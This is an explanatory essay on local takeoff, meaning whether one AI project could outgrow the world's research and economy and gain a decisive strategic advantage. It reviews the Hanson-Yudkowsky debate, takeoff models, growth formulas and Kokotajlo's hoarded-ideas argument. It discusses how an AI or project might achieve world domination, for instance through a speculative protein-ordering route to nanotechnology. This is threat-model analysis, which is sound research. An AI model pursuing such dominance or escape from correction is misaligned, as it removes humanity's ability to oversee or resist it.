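# Whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world's research and economy

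## What it would mean for one project to outgrow the world

Local takeoff is a hypothetical course of AI development in which rapid improvement stays concentrated in one project, and that project comes to outpace everyone else combined. A project is any organisation, or any AI system together with the people and machines it directs, that acts as a single unit. Several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe assume that something like this could happen. If one laboratory's systems can out-invent and out-produce the rest of humanity, nobody outside can correct the laboratory's mistakes or resist whoever or whatever controls it. Without such a lead, a dangerous system would have to contend with many others nearly as capable.

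The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point of this process a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term slightly more concretely, to mean unilateral military and economic dominance over everyone else. On either reading, the term describes an ability that a project could have and never use.

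The requirement that a project act as a single unit excludes cases where many owners control copies of the same AI. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, noted that the copies of one AI program might together be worth more than all human work without giving anybody a decisive strategic advantage, because different owners would direct different copies. Most technologies spread that way. A company that licenses its model to thousands of customers does not outgrow them just because its product is widely used.

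### Speed and concentration

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories don't specify how many projects take part.

AI progress can be fast even if it is shared among many projects. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against local takeoff in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepted that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. He disputed how fast one AI system would grow relative to the entire rest of the world, in a remark quoted on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. The same page lists the AI researcher Paul Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion in which no single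 project gets far ahead. Gradual progress can also be concentrated in one project. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a takeoff lasting several years in which 30% of the strategically relevant research happens inside one corporation, and thought this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

So evidence that AI is improving quickly, or that its improvement is speeding up, does not show that the improvement will be concentrated in one project, though it may make that question more important.

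The research claim is that one project could make AI progress faster than all outside researchers combined, while the economic claim is that it could produce more than the rest of the world's economy. The research claim could come true well before the economic one, or without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that an acceleration could take place inside AI laboratories before much economic deployment. A laboratory in that position would have extraordinary software but would still depend on outside suppliers for its electricity.

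### What AI research runs on

Compute is the computing power that chips, data centres and electricity provide for training, running and experimenting with AI models. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) divides its uses into serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a developer that uses more of its compute to serve customers has less for research. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. It also separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies.

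Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that get more capability out of the same compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the part of AI research that AI systems can feed back into most quickly, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware has to wait for manufacturing and construction. If AI systems improve AI software and the improved software then does more research, this loop could produce a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress that needs no additional chips.

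Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and no other input, such as compute for experiments, becomes the limit. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds researchers faster than the remaining problems get harder, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. But because *r* describes the difficulty of the research, a high value could apply to every laboratory at once, in which case they would all accelerate.

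### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are than a follower's at the same moment, while a lead in time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. People often confuse the two, as Kokotajlo did in a 2019 argument for local takeoff before noticing the mistake.

Kokotajlo's correction compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, the distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car stays exactly three seconds behind. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and 90% come from public research that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies most of the acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the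 gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

A lead in capability can grow while the lead in time stays the same, which weakens a popular argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine" in which, once AI systems do the research, any gap between the leading actor and the others can only grow, so even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable. That may be right about capability if nothing leaks out, but a follower that stays six months behind will still get everything the leader has now, six months late. Six months may be too late if progress is fast enough. Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead in time needed for a decisive strategic advantage shrinks as progress speeds up, from about 30 years at the pace since the industrial revolution to somewhere between 0.3 and 3 years in a takeoff 10 to 100 times faster.

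A lead can take longer to close than the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower that starts six months behind by that count needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

### The research test

Suppose a project holds a share *s* of the world's AI research inputs, and research output rises in proportion to inputs. To match everyone else's combined output, the project must produce (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much per unit of input as the others do. That is 99 times as much at a 1% share and 9 times as much at a 10% share. At a 50% share, the project needs no advantage.

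Ten percent is a realistic figure for a large developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents out of 12 to 16 million. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. At 15%, the required factor falls from nine to a little under six. A developer's share of research compute could well be higher than its share of all AI compute, much of which runs recommendation systems and other products. Compute is also only one research input, so nine is a rough estimate.

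Running millions of AI researchers would not by itself let one project outgrow the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the few thousand people such companies employ. But outsiders with equally good systems and nine times the compute could run nine times as many. For the takeoff to be local, the project would have to make up for that ninefold difference with something the others lack, such as better models, better methods or an ability to get more out of each experiment.

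Diminishing returns complicate this calculation, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems can't be divided. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the same square-root rule applies to the project and to the rest of the world, and the rest of the world pools its efforts, a project with a tenth of the world's inputs produces a third as much as everyone else. It then needs to triple its output to match them, whereas without diminishing returns it would need to multiply it by nine. But tripling its output by adding more of the same AI workers would take nine times as many of them.

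A project can also lower the required factor by increasing its share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer whose compute grows a third faster than the world's, as OpenAI's recently did, would double its share in about two and a half years. An increase from 10% to 20% would cut the required factor from 9 to 4.

### The economic test

Christiano wrote in a guest contribution to Grace's notes that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano added in the discussion that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

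A project need not make the jump all at once, however. It could grow. Suppose it starts with a share *s* of world output and grows at a continuous rate *g*, while everyone else grows at *w*. The rest of the world begins (1 − *s*)/*s* times as large, and that ratio shrinks at the rate *g* − *w*. The project reaches half of world output after

t = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*g* − *w*).

A project with 0.1% of world output would have to grow 999-fold relative to the rest of the world to match its output. If the project doubles every year while the rest of the world grows 3% a year, their continuous growth rates are 0.69 and 0.03, a difference of 0.66. The natural logarithm of 999 is 6.91, so the project would need 6.91/0.66 years, or a little over ten. If it doubled every month, it would need ten months.

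| Starting share of world output | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13.9 years | 6.8 years | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 10.4 years | 5.1 years | 10 months |
| 1% | 6.9 years | 3.4 years | 7 months |
| 25% | 1.7 years | 10 months | 7 weeks |

Starting small is a modest handicap. With yearly doubling, a project a tenth the size needs only about three and a half more years. The difference between the growth rates matters more, as does how long the project can sustain it. If the project's technology spreads and the rest of the world begins to double every two years, the ten-year case becomes a twenty-year case. If the rest of the world grows as fast as the project, the project never catches up.

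The bottom row of the table is roughly the position of the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. It would need fewer than two doublings relative to everyone else, while the company in the second row would need ten. A trading bloc could start even further ahead, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Forethought argues that where countries trade freely, the bloc is the right unit to consider because its members grow together. An argument that works for a larger actor may therefore fail for a smaller one.

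A company would struggle mainly to build physical capital fast enough. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson supposes that one firm has a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the firm has nine months before a rival catches up, its capital must double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against such speed immediately after human-level AI arrives, when he expects a doubling time of about a year. He later judged it more plausible for the stronger systems that would follow a software intelligence explosion. Overall, he considers it "plausible" but "unlikely" that a single company would outgrow the world.

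Half of world output is also only a rough marker for a decisive strategic advantage. A project might need much less in some cases, such as if it gained control of a government from within, as Kokotajlo imagines a corporation doing. It might also need more. Christiano thought states were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's.

### Why revenue misleads

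A developer's revenue is a bad figure to use in the economic test, because world output counts value added, which is sales minus the goods and services bought from other firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.5 billion and its cloud compute bill as $6.8 billion. Subtracting the bill from the revenue gives a negative contribution, although national accountants would add some of the research spending back as investment.

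Developers also record revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of comparable sales as revenue, so the same customer spending could add five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as to OpenAI's.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If that pace continued, the formula would put the company past half of world output in under two years, but Epoch AI called the pace almost certainly unsustainable.

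Revenue can also understate a project's growth, and for local takeoff this may be the more serious fault. A commenter on Grace's notes observed that someone who became 10,000 times better at building houses, but built one only for themselves, would add nothing to the measured local economy. Similarly, a project that kept its discoveries for internal use could grow very fast while its sales stayed flat.

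### Where evidence can come from

There is some kind of evidence for almost every quantity in the two tests. Since the 2008 debate, people have argued about whether a project could keep its discoveries to itself and still grow. Mathematical models show what follows from a given rate of copying or value of *r*, but they can't establish that the values are right. Evidence on how long secrets last comes from studies of older industries, whose firms had no AI researchers, and, for AI itself, from known cases of copying and measured gaps between developers, nearly all involving companies that sell what they make. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research help in estimating the productivity factor, though a figure from one company doesn't show whether its rivals gained as much. Company accounts and supply chains are mainly relevant to the economic claim. Forecasts cover both claims, but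 their quality depends on the forecasters' judgment.

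## The argument over sharing and self-sufficiency

The fullest argument about local takeoff took place in November and December 2008 on a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared, and continued at a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for an AI that rapidly improves itself until it is far smarter than anything else. He expected this to take weeks or hours, though he thought his argument would still hold if it took two years.

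### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, and sometimes they do so in a circle, as when tool A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. Such circles can produce a burst of progress, but it usually runs out. Hanson counted at most three such circles in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's founders believe they have found another. They plan to sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements to themselves, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when their costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

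The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team and a plan for reinvesting its gains. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing future software would have helped the team much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

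This is only one case, and it is a weak test of hoarding because Engelbart showed his inventions to the world and was not trying to take over anything.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if competitors start with unequal resources, if past wins help produce future ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors buy inputs from one another, if information leaks, or if they share standards that make leaked information easier to use. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much less of an advantage over their contemporaries than early life forms or early humans did. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

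### The advantages of trade

Hanson made his other main argument earlier, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which claimed that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies, factories and AI systems as something like a small prehistoric tribe that makes nearly everything it needs, although people have become rich by depending more on others.

One of his examples was a proposal by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, for refrigerator-sized factories that could make almost any consumer product from a design and a few standard chemicals. Manufacturing was then about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in manufacturing was about 5%. Precise control over atoms would directly lower only the cost of that capital. To lower the other costs of manufacturing, somebody would also have to automate quality control, waste management and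 error recovery, and fit it all into one machine.

In the essay, Hanson applied the same criticism to what he called a local singularity, in which one small group suddenly grows big enough to take over everything. For this to happen, progress in the group's field must depend only on advances within that field, which the group can keep producing by itself, and that progress alone must be enough to take over the world. These two conditions are close to the research claim and the economic claim. Hanson wrote that no technology so far had fitted the description, and that when regions were isolated from one another in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

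Hanson accepted that high levels of self-sufficiency are physically possible, but argued that they put a group at a disadvantage, because groups that trade are also becoming more capable and stay ahead of isolated ones. A project would therefore need to be able to survive without suppliers and also grow faster alone than everyone else grows together.

In his first response, *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected that a sudden takeover using nanotechnology would need at least a small country or a very large corporation, and more likely a large country. He didn't expect a small laboratory to manage it unless AI could already do much of the design work, an exception that had become his main case by 2008.

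### A mind that reinvests in itself

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outgrown the rest of the world, and gave two reasons. The first was that better tools did little to improve the thinking that produces better tools. If word processing removes only a tenth as much of the labour of writing as Engelbart supposed, an expected 20% improvement turns out to be 2%, and the next improvement is smaller still. The second was that a company gets most of the progress it uses from outside. If it creates only 1% of that progress, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%, so it may as well sell its inventions.

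So the two men disagreed less about UberTool than it first appears. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI could escape both limits, because it would be improving itself and could do the intellectual work that companies get from thousands of outside engineers.

He explained the first part with compound interest. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so total earnings *y* grow in a straight line: d*y*/d*t* = *m*. Someone who reinvests the interest gets d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which is exponential growth. In Yudkowsky's view, humans have reinvested the gains from science in more knowledge but never in the brain, which has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own ways of thinking would reinvest in both.

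His worked example used Moore's law, which he took as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months. Suppose the engineers are themselves software, running on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months by the calendar and the third four and a half. If *y* is the amount of thinking time that has passed for the engineers and *t* is calendar time, then in suitable units

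d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

which goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky did not think this would literally happen, since physics limits computation and other bottlenecks would intervene. He did think that a self-improving system would probably either fizzle out or explode, because a steady climb at a human pace needs diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Later writers make a similar point when they ask whether *r* is above or below 1.

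Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because anyone can build a model that grows to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors change together and several such feedback loops run at once, yet growth has usually been exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Another problem with Yudkowsky's example matters more for local takeoff. The example puts the entire economy on the faster chips, so all the engineers speed up together. Even if the mathematics is right, this is an argument for fast growth, not for growth concentrated in one project.

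### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

The argument about concentration relied more on two analogies. One was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in December 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. At a *k* of 0.9994 the reaction dies away, and at 1.0006 it keeps growing. Fermi had correctly calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. After that, the reactor's output could double every two minutes.

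Yudkowsky thought that AI might behave the same way. A system needs constant help from its programmers if each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement, but if each leads to slightly more than one, the improvements multiply without that help. A project that crossed this threshold a little before its rivals might then leave them far behind, even if they were following almost the same path. But the analogy depends on the neutrons staying in the pile. If one project's improvements reach other projects, they help those projects cross the threshold too. Yudkowsky relied on this point when discussing Engelbart, whose position he compared to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium is available for the reaction.

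The comparison with chimpanzees is more direct evidence, though it is a single case. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans have built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees have not. Yudkowsky inferred from this that evolution did not run into steep diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and that a modest difference in design can produce an enormous difference in power.

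Hanson replied that the chimpanzees couldn't copy the improvement. Useful genes don't cross between species, so better brains could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations have also spread by imitation and communication, and latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains. In 2011 he added that the decisive human advantage may have been culture, which accumulates discoveries but brings little benefit until a species has enough language and contact to support it. In that case, humans didn't need a great leap in brain design. Whichever explanation is right, the comparison supports local takeoff only if rival AI projects are as unable to learn from each other as separate species are.

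### Whether improvements spread between systems

Yudkowsky thought AI projects were nearly self-sufficient. AI researchers in 2008 used many incompatible designs, and nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. He argued that even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own internal concept of it, and neither could simply read the other's. Code improvements would be just as hard to share, because a change that helps one design may make no sense in another. AIs sophisticated enough to understand and adapt each other's methods could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

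Hanson expected AI designs to converge. New technologies often begin in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few standard ones. Commercial developers also have more reason than academics to make their work compatible. He distinguished a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many small, separable things it has learned. If most developers share an architecture and progress comes mainly from accumulating content, the AI industry might grow very fast, but one project would struggle to get far ahead.

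The designs did converge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, judges Hanson the clear winner on this point. Most leading systems are neural networks, and a great many use the same design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Developers also reuse parts of trained networks, and can sometimes combine two image generators just by averaging their internal numbers.

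A commenter on the retrospective judged Yudkowsky right on the same point. As far as they could tell, the averaging trick works only for image generators. Two language models cannot exchange what they have learned by sharing their internal representations, and developers mostly train new systems without reusing the old ones.

That seems a fair defence of what Yudkowsky said about apples, but it doesn't justify his conclusion. A follower doesn't need to transplant the leader's concepts if it can read about the leader's methods and train its own system. It can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, as the commenter acknowledged. Yudkowsky's argument depends on improvements staying with the project that made them, and for most of the history of language models they haven't. He had already conceded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 technical report, that chess programs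 had benefited from shared techniques.

Still, much of this sharing was voluntary. Researchers published their methods because their employers allowed it, and a project that expected to take over the world might not. Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2008 when he described three possible landscapes for a technology. In the smoothest, nobody could dominate even if all competitors kept their work secret. In a steeper one, a leader could dominate, but only if competitors did not share. In the steepest, one participant could take part in the sharing for years, make one more discovery, and withdraw with enough of an advantage to win. He put nanotechnology in the middle category and AI in the last. The convergence on transformers is good evidence that AI methods can spread, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the leader stopped sharing. Kokotajlo later examined that case in a model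 of hoarded ideas.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated secrecy again in 2011 but didn't settle the question, and neither offered measurements. Hanson said that companies in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. Yudkowsky answered that anyone willing to spend a bit more money could keep them, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example.

### How many big insights remain

A leader could stay ahead despite some leakage if it needed only one or two discoveries. In the live debate, Hanson imagined a team with thirty insights that its competitors lack, while they have thirty that it lacks. If all of these insights are leaking, the team's overall advantage may be quite small. But if only one insight matters, whoever finds it first could lead alone for a while. Hanson called this the question of how lumpy innovation is. He compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which depends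 on thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a single machine with a function.

They also disagreed about how large an improvement would be enough. Hanson considered a series of twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness. Together they multiply it about a million times, or six orders of magnitude, which he said was nowhere near enough. He guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought that two to six orders of magnitude would take it from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology, and that more would follow from there. The improvement Hanson called inadequate was therefore at the top of the range Yudkowsky considered sufficient for the most important step, so some of their disagreement about insights was about what nanotechnology could do.

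Hanson gave the clearest account of what would change his mind in a post after the 2011 debate. He described a scenario that amounts to a strict form of the research claim. Many powerful insights into the design of thinking remain undiscovered, and a system has to be rebuilt to use each one. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it, and the AI then finds further insights more efficiently than the combined efforts of all the other teams that share their results. Hanson excluded the general advantages of computers over brains, such as speed, because every competing team would have them.

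In the live debate, Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at about ten and said that perhaps only one or two were important. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turned the argument into one about returns on investment, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gets back for the effort it spends on getting more hardware, running faster or improving its own design. Yudkowsky expected improvements in design to matter most.

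Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argued against a sudden jump. Christiano expected that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it. The essay also gave a different explanation for the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build technology, so a small change in that direction could make a huge difference. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful all along, so they are unlikely to leave such easy gains until the end.

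Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would still be far faster than any growth in history. To achieve a local takeoff, the leader would then have to outgrow a world that was already using AI nearly as good as its own. But the definition is about total world output, so it would also fit a world in which one company produced a large part of the growth.

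Progress since 2008 seems to have come more from many small insights than from a few big ones. The retrospective cites an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements. Computing power has also mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 he suspected that a desktop computer from that year, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the compute used in machine learning runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, and this increase was nearly always key to better performance.

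This makes a takeoff in somebody's basement much less likely, but it gives less reason to rule out one at a large company. Unequal resources were the first item on Hanson's own list of things that widen the gap between competitors, and if progress depends on enormous amounts of compute, only a few organisations can afford to compete.

Yudkowsky also named some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers would smoothly push an AI up to average human ability without the AI being able to improve itself. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and said it would count against his view to some degree. Language models have mostly developed this way, with people training better versions year after year. An AI that passed the level of very smart humans and kept improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion, would violate his view more strongly, and he said this should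 not happen.

### One general system or many specialised ones

Yudkowsky did better on generality. He described Hanson as expecting a large, diverse population of AIs, each competent in its own area and only collectively able to do everything that humans do. Yudkowsky thought this was like imagining an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. In his view, an AI that could do biology research the way people do would need abilities that also let it learn many other jobs.

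Large language models fit this well, since a single model can write software, translate and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 was even simpler and more general than he had argued, so reality turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was. The retrospective found no clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalise so widely, though it did find the argument that human-level AI would be broad.

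Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, but Yudkowsky thought most of it was bogus. Modern systems don't need Cyc, but they do need an enormous amount of human knowledge, which they get by training on a large part of everything people have written. Hanson was therefore right that content would be essential, as he had always said, but wrong about how to supply it.

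Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He took this as evidence that an AI could discard centuries of accumulated knowledge and do better. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. According to the retrospective, a later program for StarCraft II, a video game that has hidden information and is more like the real world than Go, needed human data to get started. But OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another game with hidden information, learned by playing against itself.

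Drexler offered a third picture in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task, such as developing new services. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could. AI research would speed up as developers automated more of its steps, and no single system would have to rewrite itself. Hanson took up the idea the same year in a post called *How Lumpy AI Services?*, arguing that one system would come to dominate such an economy only if AI innovation were far lumpier than innovation usually is.

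Drexler's account has no self-modifying mind like Yudkowsky's, but AI capability could still become concentrated in one project. A company that owned most of the services and used them to build better ones could get the same feedback loop, with the company as a whole taking the place of the mind. Language models have ended up somewhere between the two accounts, since developers build a few general models and sell them for many separate tasks.

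The generality of these models helps the case for local takeoff in one respect. Hanson argued in 2011 that a competitor can easily be better at one thing but will find it hard to be better at many things at once. A company with the best general model may be ahead in many fields. But several companies have built general models by similar methods, so generality has made leads broader without giving any company a monopoly.

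### How much a project could do alone

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI company would remain tied to its trading partners as long as it needed their chips and electricity. It could not improve what it bought from them, so its gains would compound only through the part of the process it controlled. His answer was that nanotechnology could replace most of these suppliers, because a factory could then build almost anything from atoms, including solar cells and copies of itself.

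He admitted that this would probably happen gradually. A machine might make 25%, 50% or 99% of its own parts and still need one last expensive computer chip from outside. By the time one country could do without suppliers, others might be close behind. He was therefore willing to believe in a gradual, widely shared transition to nanotechnology, but not to AI, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could get nanotechnology quickly, perhaps by ordering custom proteins over the internet and using them to build the first machines. Hanson replied that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world.

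The argument depends heavily on the proteins, because without some such shortcut, an AI that had won the research race would still have to outgrow the rest of the world's economy using ordinary factories and suppliers.

Yudkowsky also argued against Hanson's faith in specialisation. He pointed out that the typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing. This argument looks weaker now that AI developers do most of their computing on specialised chips in huge data centres and still depend on a long chain of suppliers. So far AI has needed more specialisation, though advanced AI could still reverse the trend.

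### Who was right

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's predictions were probably a little better overall, though anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson is plausible. It credits Yudkowsky with clear successes in predicting that Cyc would fail and that AI would arrive before software copies of human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. It favors Hanson on shared designs, the spread of improvements between projects, and the importance of compute. One commenter gave Yudkowsky an obvious advantage on general designs and how soon AI would arrive, and Hanson an obvious advantage on compute, massive capital investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

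A total score is not very informative about local takeoff, however, because some of the predictions are more relevant to it than others. Yudkowsky could be right about Cyc, brain copies and the arrival of AI even if a dozen companies advanced together. Hanson's successes are mostly about why companies would advance together. He is further ahead on whether one project pulls away from the rest than he is in the total score.

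The main weakness in Hanson's record is that human researchers did most of the work during the period it covers. Yudkowsky's main prediction was about what happens once an AI can strongly improve itself, which he expected by the time it could do AI research as well as people can. He also expected improvements to stay local before then, and the record counts against him on that point. Hanson's advantage so far is good evidence about how AI knowledge spreads when people produce it and companies sell the results, but weaker evidence about a project whose AI systems make most of the discoveries and whose owners choose not to share them.

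## Mathematical models of a leader and its followers

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a project could pull away by keeping its discoveries to itself, but they didn't calculate how far ahead it would get. Several later models do, and their results depend mostly on how much followers can copy and on whether the lead is in capability or in time.

### Comparing the lead with the length of the takeoff

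In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second project starts one. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff lasting months could have either outcome.

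Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop to estimate the usual gap between a leader and its follower. The second country trailed by about one month in putting a person into space, four years in building a fission bomb, and five years in building missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical.

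A project could still win with a lead shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months the AI reaches what he called the crossover, when it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world do together. Progress is much faster in the remaining three months. A leader with a six-month head start would then have a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover.

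Another of Bostrom's examples shows how steep the last part could be. Suppose outside effort alone doubles an AI's capability every 18 months, and the AI then begins to add its own effort in proportion to its capability. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and the AI improves a thousandfold within 18 months. When it reaches that point, a follower one month behind on the same curve would have improved only about 25-fold. So even the smallest gap on Bostrom's list would leave the leader 40 times as capable as the follower.

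But this calculation assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader and that the lead lasts until the crossover. In the 2014 reading group, Grace pointed out that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader's initial six-month lead might therefore be much shorter by the time it reaches the steep part of the curve.

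### Hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even without a sudden jump. Following Christiano, he assumed that the future would resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and he thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over in that case.

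His argument began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination at several points since the industrial revolution, and he based his figure of 0.3 to 3 years for a faster takeoff on this conclusion.

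To explain how a project might get such a lead, Kokotajlo described a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Each project can use its own hoard and all published ideas, so the one with the largest hoard can use the most ideas, even though the others together discover far more. If this is right, a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without the research claim being true, because it would only need to be well ahead of each rival separately. Rivals could pool their hoards, but Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult in AI research, and that a successful coalition would itself count as a project.

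In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and a one-year lead shrinks to six months as some secrets leak. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the industrial revolution, but the correct figure is 5 to 50 years, since it is half a year at 10 to 100 times the speed. The lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

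His more serious error, which led him to retract the argument, was to confuse a lead in capability with a lead in time. If no project shares anything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, but the follower stays the same number of months behind.

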